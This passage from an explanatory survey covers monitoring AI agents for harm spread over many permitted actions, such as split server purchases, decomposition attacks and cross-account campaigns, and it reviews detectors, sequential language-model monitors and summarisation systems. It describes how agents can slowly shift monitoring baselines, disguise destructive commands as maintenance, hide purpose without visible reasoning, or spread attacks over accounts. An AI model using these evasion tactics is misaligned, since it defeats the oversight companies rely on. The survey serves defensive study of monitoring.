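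All these calculations also require a known baseline. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that this requirement is impractical for the text that AI systems read and write. Its method instead bets on how the data may have changed, based on past observations, and treats large winnings as evidence of a change.

An agent can slowly manipulate a baseline that keeps updating. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an agent reads 30 percent more files in a week than its average over the previous four weeks. An agent that starts at 100 files and reads 10 percent more each week stays at most about 26 percent above that average. After 25 weeks it reads about 1,080 files a week, and the monitor has never raised an alarm. With a fixed baseline of 100, the monitor would have raised one after three weeks. But a fixed baseline also flags agents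 whose legitimate workload grows, so somebody has to review and update it.

### A few weak signals among many actions

Adding up scores works best when much of the record carries the signal. If only 15 of 1,000 actions carry it, the other 985 can hide it in the total. Looking for the single most suspicious action doesn't help either if none is extreme. In 2004, David Donoho and Jiashun Jin analysed higher criticism, a statistic for such cases.

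The monitor first gives each action a p-value, which is the chance that a harmless action would look at least as suspicious. Harmless p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1 percent of them fall below 0.01. Let n be the number of actions and N(t) the number with a p-value below t. Higher criticism compares N(t) with its expected value at many cut-offs and takes the largest result:

HC = max over t of [N(t) − nt] / √(nt(1 − t))

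Suppose 1,000 actions give these counts:

| Cut-off t | Expected if harmless | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 65 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

Fewer than one in 20,000 harmless records this long would have 25 or more p-values below 0.01, although trying many cut-offs makes a false alarm somewhat more likely. If the lowest p-value is 0.0004, no single action stands out, because a third of harmless records this long contain a p-value that low or lower.

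Donoho and Jin also showed that a test can sometimes detect that a set contains signals even when they can't be reliably identified. In the example, about 10 of the 25 suspicious actions are probably harmless, but the statistic doesn't show which, so a reviewer would know that something may be wrong with the record but couldn't list the actions responsible. The method also requires accurate p-values for rare events, and therefore many harmless records, and it again assumes that actions are independent.

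### Linking events that are far apart

When weeks of ordinary activity separate two related actions, a monitor may do better to follow the connections between them than their order in time. Security teams that look for slow intrusions build provenance graphs, which use arrows to show which programs, files and network connections started, read or wrote to which others. For example, one agent might read a customer database and save a summary, and another might email the summary outside the company three weeks later. Thousands of events may separate the two actions in the log, but in the graph the database is four steps from the email, through the first agent, the summary and the second agent.

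*SentinelAgent* (2025) applies this idea to groups of agents, looking for anomalies in single points, connections and whole paths. A graph stops being useful if almost everything connects to everything else, for example because all the agents write to one shared file.

A graph may also be unnecessary when a language model can read the record directly. Ma and colleagues had an auditing agent examine 100 recorded runs with a labelled graph, an unlabelled graph and no graph. In all three conditions, it found the risks the researchers had planted. The records were limited in length, so the result may not hold for months of activity by a whole company's agents.

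### Detectors built for agents

Several groups have built anomaly detectors for agents since 2025. Most have tested them on errors and attacks, so there is little evidence yet on how well they detect permitted actions that add up to a forbidden outcome.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first represented each step of an agent's plan as a list of numbers and averaged the lists. Standard detectors applied to the average had F1 scores of at most 0.69, because averaging hid one or two odd steps. A neural network that read the steps in order and compared them with the task scored 0.88 on one set of plans and 0.94 on another. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 10 percent of normal plans in the first set and roughly 4 percent in the second.

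GPT-5 had created the abnormal plans by inserting one to three wrong steps, such as closing a music app partway through a search for songs. Unlike the server orders, these steps don't fit the task. Advani also reports recall of 86 and 92 percent on two outside collections of failures, but neither contains normal plans, so a detector that flagged everything would have achieved 100 percent recall. The network's F1 score fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. The network compresses every plan into a summary of the same size, so it may lose the additional evidence that a longer record should offer.

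*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies the system-call idea to agents' tool calls. Its detector checks whether the tools ran in an order consistent with past runs, and then whether the contents of the calls make sense together. The second check is meant to catch errors such as a medical agent sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The detector had F1 scores of 0.96 for corporate procurement and 0.93 for healthcare, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in each setting. A purchase split into several orders could pass both checks if each order followed the usual procedure and was for a server that the team really wanted.

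A detector can also learn from labelled errors. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a small language model using 63,484 runs, half of which contained an error the researchers had introduced. Training raised the model's average F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82 and its success at locating and describing the error from 6 to 54 percent. One kind of error is reaching a goal in more steps than necessary. Placing six server orders where one would do counts as this kind of error because it is inefficient, whether or not the orders avoid the approval limit. A buyer who uses six vendors because each has only one server in stock might look just as inefficient.

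Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested cumulative sums on agents using 2,823 runs. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of an agent's next step, such as its wording and choice of tool, and adds up the prediction errors. Most of the failures were faults that Dubey had introduced, such as endless loops and corrupted data. The monitor caught more failures than a simpler detector without memory, by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start of the fault and by 40 points when at least nine did.

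In one study, all the monitors that measured surprise at each step failed to detect a gradual change of goal, although abrupt changes were mostly easy to detect. When an agent drifts slowly, each step is still predictable from the last, so almost no prediction error accumulates. Comparing each step with the original task might work better, though the one measure that tracked consistency over the whole run detected slow drift only weakly.

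The baseline also didn't carry over to a different model. A monitor calibrated on one model's runs had an AUROC of 0.527 on another model doing the same tasks, and it flagged 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. A company that switches its agent to a new model will therefore probably need to collect new healthy runs before it can rely on the alarms. On an outside collection of failures, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8 percent of them at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms.

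Some detectors for groups of agents look for an agent that differs from the rest. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines each agent's responses with those of its neighbours and of the whole group, then scores how much the agent differs from the others. The detector trains on normal groups, with random noise added to some agents' data to imitate attacks. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also trains on unattacked groups, and adds an explanation to each agent's score.

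In a later test, *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reported AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82 for BlindGuard when agents acted in step with each other, but only 0.50 to 0.55, close to guessing, when they didn't. More basically, a detector that looks for an odd member can fail when the harmful agents all behave alike. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, the five service agents that jointly overspent were all paying compensation, so such a detector might not have flagged any of them. Finding such a group requires linking the agents by their combined effect.

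### When unusual and forbidden don't match

The main objection to anomaly detection is that many unusual actions are allowed and some forbidden ones are routine. A company that opens a new office may place more orders in a week than it normally does in a year, all with approval. If a purchasing agent has split every large purchase since its first day, a detector trained on its records will treat splitting as normal. It might then raise an alarm the first time the agent sends a large order for approval.

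Explicit rules avoid this problem for the outcomes they cover. Dubey compared the monitor with simple checks, such as whether a total in the agent's answer matched the results its tools had returned. The monitor caught 54 percent of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. The checks caught 60 percent, or 96 percent with an added test that the agent had made every required tool call, and flagged no healthy runs. They worked because the correct answer was well defined. Dubey had written them after looking at these failures, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93 percent with the added test and raised no false alarms.

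A company can use a statistical detector and a rule together, and how it combines them affects both how many harmful cases it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Suppose the detector catches 80 percent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, while the rule catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent. If their errors are independent, raising an alarm when either one flags a case catches 92 percent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 14.5 percent of harmless ones. Requiring both to flag a case reduces false positives to 0.5 percent but catches only 48 percent of harmful cases.

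A statistical detector can also find groups of actions for a rule to cover. The purchasing rule misses the split purchase if each server order names a different need. A detector could identify that one team has ordered an unusual number of compatible parts and flag the orders as possibly related. A rule checker could then compare their total with the limit and look for an approval. If no rule applies to an unusual group, a person could review it and perhaps write a new rule.

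In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested using rules to select which actions a language model examines. The rules look for risky single actions and for sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. On a public benchmark, this method caught 72.8 percent of unsafe runs, compared with 81.5 percent when the model examined every action, but it used 69 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than examining every action did.

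It also flagged fewer safe runs in the final test, 4 of 68 compared with 8 of 68. But it had flagged 8 of 33 in an earlier validation set, so its false positive rate is uncertain. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the cheaper system missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks logged only by a number, which didn't show what the agent had clicked.

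## Language models that read an agent's whole record

The purchasing rule adds up orders for the same need, but it can't recognise that six differently worded requests describe one set of servers. A language model often can, because it can compare what the requests are for, which fixed rules and statistical detectors can't do. It can also check an agent's actions against parts of the mandate that nobody has turned into a rule. But a language model is slower and more expensive than rules or detectors, so a company has to decide how much of the record the model reads and what to ask it.

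### A check after every request

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* tests a direct version of this idea, using a small language model outside the conversation as the monitor. Each time the user sends a request, the monitor reads it together with all the earlier ones and judges whether they are leading to a harmful goal. If it raises an alarm, the system can stop the agent before it carries out the latest request. An alarm counts as a success if it comes no later than the request that makes the harmful goal achievable.

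In the server purchase, the monitor would first read one request for a $4,000 server and find nothing wrong. At the next check it would read two requests, and if both mentioned the same database upgrade, it could report that they belong together. It would also need information about the $5,000 limit, since buying two servers is not harmful in itself.

The researchers built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks that cover agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking parts. Without such a monitor, GPT-4o carried out 87 percent of the divided tasks on average. With a carefully written prompt, the best small monitor had a defence success rate of 93 percent. It did better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, while reducing cost by 90 percent and delay by 50 percent. The researchers concluded that guarding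 against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

The monitor rereads all the earlier requests at every check, so it matters how much compute the model uses. Over n requests it reads n(n + 1)/2 requests in total, counting repeats, which is 28 for an attack of seven requests and 20,100 for a run of 200. Reusing the model's processing of earlier text reduces the compute needed, but a small model is still preferable for long runs.

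The monitors also remained effective when attackers inserted random harmless tasks between the harmful ones and used automated tools to search for weaknesses. By contrast, an earlier paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, found that the best monitors identified malicious intent with up to 86 percent accuracy on 50 agent tasks, but that adding unrelated tasks drastically reduced accuracy. Neither simple changes to the prompt nor more capable models reliably helped. The better prompt may explain some of the difference, but a company should test its own monitor with harmless work mixed in.

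### Alarms that come too early

Pramod and colleagues turned the 1,165 agent tasks in DecomposedHarm, half of them harmful, into full conversations in which another model wrote the agent's replies and tool results. They then compared monitors that read different parts of each conversation. In one conversation, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 to collect passwords, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm in this case counts as well timed if it comes between messages 25 and 68.

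The table shows results for monitors that ran on Gemma 4, with at most 10 percent of harmless conversations flagged. The last column gives the share of all harmful conversations in which the first alarm was well timed.

| What the monitor read | What it judged | Recall | Well-timed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action in it | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
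| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that a model had picked out | The quotations | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation raised recall by 16 to 17 percentage points. But the single-action check caught 78.4 percent of the attacks, which means many of them must include at least one message that looks suspicious on its own. The attacks in DecomposedHarm are therefore easier to detect than the locally benign attacks in Hu and Wang's proof, and the 93 percent success rate may not hold for those attacks.

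The monitor that judged intent caught the most attacks but usually raised the alarm too early. It often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful act, which was scored as early even though stopping the agent then would be useful. Other early alarms flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined, nothing harmful had happened in the conversation at all. Stopping an agent at every suspicious preparatory step would also interrupt honest work, much as a purchasing monitor would if it held the first server order because more might follow.

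The monitors also had trouble with refusals. The researchers made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the first harmful step came up. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies on most of the ten models tested. A company might want to know that a user tried something harmful, but it would need to separate those alarms from alarms about the agent.

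### Plausible steps and cover stories

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a harder test of whether a model can infer purpose. It contains 1,000 records of five to ten steps, arranged in pairs. Each pair shows the same task done once honestly and once with a hidden aim. The monitor reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, a university department publishes its admission criteria, changes their weights and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step is normal procedure, but taken together they may mean the department is preparing to admit candidates it has already chosen.

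| Judge | F1 score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Flagging every record | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Guard models | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The human score excludes some annotators who did very badly, so it somewhat overstates how well an ordinary reviewer would do. Reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two careful people disagree about the purpose of the same steps, no monitor can agree with both.

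Models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. GPT-5.4 missed 31 percent of the unethical records, but none of its alarms were false. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14 percent, but if 8 percent of real records were unethical, about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

The smaller models performed worse when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning lowered one Qwen3 version's F1 score from 0.796 to 0.588 and raised its share of missed cases from 27 to 52 percent. An analysis of the reasoning found two common causes. The models judged the steps one at a time even though they had the whole record, or they accepted a step because it followed a formal procedure.

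A company can write the monitor's instructions to counter both habits. The instructions can require the monitor to state what the steps would achieve together before judging whether any one is acceptable. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, reviewers who were told to work as hostile security testers also approved fewer exploits. A monitor can check innocent explanations too. For example, if a purchasing agent writes that the vendor sells only one server per order, the monitor can look up the vendor's terms.

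Zhang and colleagues ran a small simulation in which a compromised agent disguised a command to destroy a data store as routine maintenance. Their monitor flagged the command before it could execute in all ten attack runs and raised no alarm in ten harmless runs. Since few of the harmless runs involved legitimate sensitive work, the test doesn't show whether the monitor could tell real maintenance from a false claim of it.

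### Long records

A language model can read only a limited amount at once, and related actions may be hard to spot among thousands of others. One method uses a first model call to copy out the relevant passages and a second to score them. In Pramod and colleagues' test, the monitor that used this method had the best-timed alarms, with only slightly lower recall than the monitors that read everything. The method fails if the first call leaves out a passage whose importance depends on something later in the record.

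A monitor can also keep notes. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history did poorly. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links from one change to the next reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93 to 47 percent. This suggests that keeping notes on suspicious links can help a monitor more than seeing more of the history.

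### Summarising the summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which Anthropic uses for records too long to read. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer, and it monitors for misuse that no single action reveals. For example, a request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by producing large numbers of false clicks.

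A language model first summarises each interaction, including any screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the outside world, and details such as the language used. A second summary then covers hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user. It describes the kinds of use, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews the second summary. The reviewer reads that summary, then the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

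If a user has 400 interactions of 50,000 tokens each, the full record is 20 million tokens. Summaries of 300 tokens each total only 120,000 tokens, which a model can read at once. This makes it easy to see 400 clicks on the same advertisement.

Anthropic gave the model a description of possible harms and told it to flag any other clearly harmful use as well. The model flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which the description had not listed. Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful use it found was a limited amount of advertising spam.

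Anthropic staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to assess harm. If 2 percent are incomplete, a user with 300 interactions would have about six summaries that left out something important.

The larger risk is that a summary can be complete for its own interaction and still omit a detail that matters only when combined with details from other interactions. The summary of one server order might accurately read "bought a server from an approved vendor, within the spending limit". But if it leaves out the price and the project, the second summary can't use them to link the six orders. The staff rated each summary against its own interaction, so their ratings couldn't measure this kind of omission. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the second-stage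 reports is harder to measure, though reviewers found them highly reliable in practice.

A company can reduce the loss by deciding in advance which details every summary must keep. For purchases, these would include the amount, item, vendor, date and original request. Software can copy the amounts from the order system and add them up, so the total doesn't depend on a model's wording. The random sample also helps, because it can include interactions that the model didn't flag as important and cite.

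Grouping summaries by user also misses a click farm that makes a few clicks from each of hundreds of accounts. Detecting it requires linking those accounts.

### Choosing which actions to read

Another way to save money is to have a cheap program, called a gate, decide when to run the language model. In the system by Zhang and colleagues, the gate is the set of rules that select actions. When a rule matches an action the agent is about to take, the language model reads the task and the agent's recent record, then rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones. The gate reduced the average number of model checks from 8.15 to 2.33 per run.

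A gate that looks at single actions can reintroduce the problem that reading the whole record was meant to solve. If it passes on only orders above $5,000, none of the six server orders will reach the language model, however good the model is at recognising a split purchase. The gate can work without recognising the harm, as long as it selects one action late enough in the series for the model to look back over the earlier ones. Selecting the second server order would be enough, but if the gate selected only the first, the model would have no earlier order to add to it.

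Random checks offer some protection because an agent can't predict them. If the gate also sent a random 5 percent of all orders for review, it would have about a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of selecting at least one of the last five server orders. Keeping a running total per team would work better for this purchase and would take very little computation. Zhang and colleagues' gate includes rules about sequences of actions for the same reason.

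Some misses came from the language model's ratings rather than the gate. In five of the unsafe runs that only full checking caught, the model examined the relevant actions but rated them too mildly, or gave too few suspicious ratings to flag the run. The rule that flags a run after three suspicious ratings accounted for eight of the 59 unsafe runs caught in the final test and caused one false alarm. In the earlier validation set, it added two correct detections and five false alarms.

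In 14 of the 59 detections, the safety filter run by the checking model's provider refused to process the record, and the researchers counted the refusal as an alarm. Without these refusals, the system would have caught at least 55.6 percent of unsafe runs, compared with the reported 72.8 percent. The filter refused one record because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it once that word was removed. Holding the agent's action after a refusal is sensible, but a refusal is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

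### Several monitors that discuss a record

When monitors disagree, a company can average their scores or let them discuss the case. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) compared the two methods using small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model read the full records of 50 agent runs, half of which contained sabotage, and rated its suspicion from 0 to 10. Groups of three models, one from each developer, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to agree on a rating.

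On the 25 sabotage runs, the ratings the models agreed on after discussion were modestly closer to the truth than the average of their original ratings. The improvement appeared in 19 of the runs. Discussion had no room to improve the ratings of the harmless runs, because the models had already given them low scores. Harmless runs that look suspicious would better test whether discussion causes false alarms.

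The researchers measured the error in the ratings, which doesn't show how many more cases a monitor would catch at a fixed false positive rate. Discussion also didn't clearly beat the best single model. Anthropic's model had a lower average error than the groups, though the difference could have been due to chance. The best model varied between the study's tasks, so a company may not know in advance which one to rely on.

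Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion. This is likely also true for monitoring but unproven, because they tested the groups only on estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing scientific papers. The result fits the earlier finding in *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* that combining several monitors doesn't reliably help. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion between them adds little information.

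Discussion can also hide useful disagreement. After the groups agreed, the models gave new individual ratings, and 417 of the 447 repeated the agreed number. A company that uses this method should keep the original ratings, because a record that one monitor scored 9 and another scored 2 may deserve a person's attention even if they later settled on 5.

### Vague instructions

Many mandates are vague, and a monitor told only to look for problems may miss an obvious one. Xu tested this with assistants that answer customers' questions about their own data, where a violation meant using another customer's data. In the easiest version, the answer was obviously the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, and a 20-line program caught every case.

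Nine language models averaged 60.9 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. In a further test with some of these models, telling them to check whether the answer was the right kind of value for the question raised the average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help, although Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their system at first asked a general question about whether an action had harmful consequences, and caught 37.0 percent of unsafe runs. After Claude revised the instructions and the gate's rules, the system caught 72.8 percent with about a third as many checks, so better instructions probably account for much of the gain.

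For the servers, a useful instruction would be to list all recent orders that meet the same need, add them up and look for an approval that covers the total. A monitor given only that instruction would miss other kinds of harm. Anthropic's monitor found the explosives purchases because its instructions also allowed it to report harms outside the list, so a company should ask for both specific checks and a report of any other harm.

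### When the record doesn't show the purpose

An agent's written reasoning is often the best evidence of why it acted, but a company can't count on having it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a December 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which removes evidence of their purpose. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent.

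Without that reasoning, to know whether an agent split a purchase because of the limit, a reviewer has to ask what it would have done with no limit. A language model can't reliably answer this by imagining it. In Xu's tests, some violations could not be recognised from one record because the wrong customer's data looked just like the right customer's. Models scored 50.4 percent when they had to imagine a second run for comparison, and 90.0 percent when Xu actually ran the assistant again with the other customer's data changed and gave the models a rule for comparing the results.

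A company could do the same in a simulation by giving its purchasing agent the original requests without an approval limit. If the agent then places one order for $24,000, the limit probably caused the split. Agents vary from run to run, so the company would need several runs. It would also have to choose what to compare. Xu found that comparing only the requested item of data caught 99.7 percent of leaks in that item but 1.4 percent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing everything caught 90.4 percent of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7 percent of harmless replies. Similarly, comparing only the number of orders would reveal a split purchase but miss an agent that had avoided the limit by renting the servers.

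## Linking activity across accounts and agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software divided the work into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

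Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They could see from the combined activity, but not from any single task, that the same group was breaking into several organisations at once and that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. They could also see that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its peak the operation sent several requests per second, too fast for a person. Claude also read far more than it wrote, a sign that it was analysing stolen data. Anthropic published few details of how it linked the accounts.

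*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group received the highest possible risk score, mainly because of how it had chained attack techniques together. The variety of its techniques would not have singled it out, because it had used 30 from a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors.

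### Keeping the most suspicious requests from each account

The simplest kind of linking joins separate sessions under one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing defences that do this. Its 50 multiple-choice biology questions were meant to be ones that a weak model can't answer and a safety-trained model refuses, since only such questions show whether an attacker gains anything from splitting a request. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3 percent of the time. When a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, the rate rose to 50.6 percent.

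A guard model trained on examples of attacks split into parts had an AUROC of 0.76 when it judged the parts one at a time, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues first tried giving a classifier each user's most recent requests. This worked when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when a user made so many harmless requests that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent.

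Their alternative keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, however old they are, and gives them to a language model to judge together. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the classifier gives high scores to half of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the others. The 30 highest-scoring requests would include about 10 harmful ones, while the 30 most recent would include one or two on average.

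This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller guard model, so the benefit depended on the model's ability to reason about the collection. A large number of harmless requests still drove up the false positive rate for every classifier. The users were also artificial, since the researchers created each one by drawing requests at random.

An attacker can avoid this defence by using several accounts, because each new account starts with an empty list. But Brown and colleagues point out that opening accounts takes effort and new payment details, and that switching between them may look unusual.

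### A monitor that compares requests from different accounts

An online stateful monitor developed in 2026 keeps its lists by subject instead of by account. It processes each request as it arrives:

1. The monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. It converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests, and assigns the request to the closest ones, whichever account it came from.
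4. It keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster and removes duplicates.
5. If the request or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious evidence, a language model reads the entries together and decides whether to block the request.

The language model is instructed to give more weight to matching evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one session. It is also instructed not to block requests merely because they mention software vulnerabilities, since people who fix vulnerabilities have to discuss them too.

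The amount of computation in step 3 depends on the number of clusters. If a million past requests form 2,000 clusters, the monitor compares a new request with 2,000 centres instead of a million requests. Recomputing the similarity of every pair of centres would take about two million comparisons. Storage also grows with the number of clusters, because each cluster stores a limited number of entries. More traffic on familiar subjects therefore adds little to the computation for each request, although more varied traffic would create more clusters.

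To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which a coordinating agent divides a difficult cybersecurity task among helper agents that each see only part of it. A standard monitor, which judges one agent's context at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. The researchers then mixed attacks into simulated traffic from harmless users:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
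|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, the stateful monitor caught 85 percent of campaigns in the heavier traffic and flagged 4.30 percent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to flag 9.01 percent of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. The stateful monitor also detected attacks about 30 percent earlier. It added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic because the language model rarely ran.

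The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to 1, a false positive rate of 1.47 percent means about 1.5 wrongly flagged conversations for each harmful one in the traffic.

During two months of adversarial testing, the researchers found and fixed failures. They also found that the monitor catches people who repeatedly try to jailbreak a model, because these people tend to reuse versions of the same prompt even when they switch accounts.

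The monitor works only if each part of an attack looks at least slightly suspicious. Six server orders from six agents might all land in one cluster, but an order for a $4,000 server isn't suspicious, so the evidence might never reach the level that triggers a call to the language model. A company could use the same clusters to decide which orders belong together, and then add up their prices.

### Finding patterns in bulk

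Another Anthropic system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), can find groups of related accounts, such as a click farm spread over hundreds of them. A language model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and software then groups similar conversations by their embeddings. A model writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can explore.

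In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Because Clio compares meanings, it also found groups whose wording varied too much for a text-matching search to detect.

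Clio finds groups after the conversations have taken place, so it can't stop a request in progress as the stateful monitor can. But nobody has to define the misuse beforehand, and it is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct broad topic, but the test didn't measure how many coordinated campaigns it would find.

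Clio is also poor at detecting rare events, because one extremely harmful conversation may not form a group. It can miss a purpose that someone has spread over requests to different models. For ordinary research on how people use Claude, Clio discards groups with few accounts to protect privacy. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations and lets a small number of staff trace the results to accounts. Linking people's conversations reduces their privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts that appear in a suspicious group.

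### When harmless users act alike

Students with the same homework send similar questions, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examines how this affects a provider that has no network or payment details linking the accounts. The paper's example is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which some developers do without permission through thousands of accounts.

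Coordinated harmless users put a limit on what any monitor can achieve. Suppose that in 20 percent of weeks, a class of students sends requests that look exactly like the campaign's. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability p also flags the class with probability p, so it raises a false alarm in at least 0.2 × p of harmless weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1 percent of weeks, p can't exceed 5 percent. In general:

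p ≤ α / π

Here α is the acceptable false alarm rate and π is the share of weeks in which such a harmless group appears. Like Hu and Wang's bound, this limit holds no matter how good the monitor's model is.

If the campaign differs slightly from harmless groups, the monitor can accumulate evidence over time. When weekly scores are independent, the best test needs about ln(1/α) / D weeks on average, where α is the false alarm rate and D measures how much evidence a typical week provides. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the test takes about 9 weeks if D is 0.5 and 46 weeks if D is 0.1.

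Khilar tested detectors by adding 50 coordinated accounts to real chat records, with each account sending about as many requests as a typical user. The detectors looked for groups of accounts whose topics departed from past traffic in the same way. In the final test, on 17 weeks of data not used to design them, the detectors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. Monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost none in tests on earlier weeks.

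The coordinated accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each test, a far larger share than a large provider would face. For example, 50 coordinated accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 percent. Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive when the share was 2.5 percent or lower. An alarm also didn't mean that the accounts had a harmful purpose. One detector flagged harmless accounts running a standard maths test, a common way to evaluate models, in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as it flagged distillation.

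Knowing even some of a campaign's accounts helps considerably in finding the others. When Khilar gave the method 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 percent of the full set. Those results used thresholds chosen with hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known. They still suggest that a provider should combine payment and network records with the content of requests, and use the accounts it can link to search for the rest.

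An investigator can also start from the result. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes a method that first identifies periods when an overall outcome looks distorted, then checks which accounts repeatedly took part. A company could similarly start with a month of unusually high server spending and look for the agents and teams behind it. This avoids comparing every account with every other, but it works only once the forbidden outcome has begun to show.

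### Who counts as one actor

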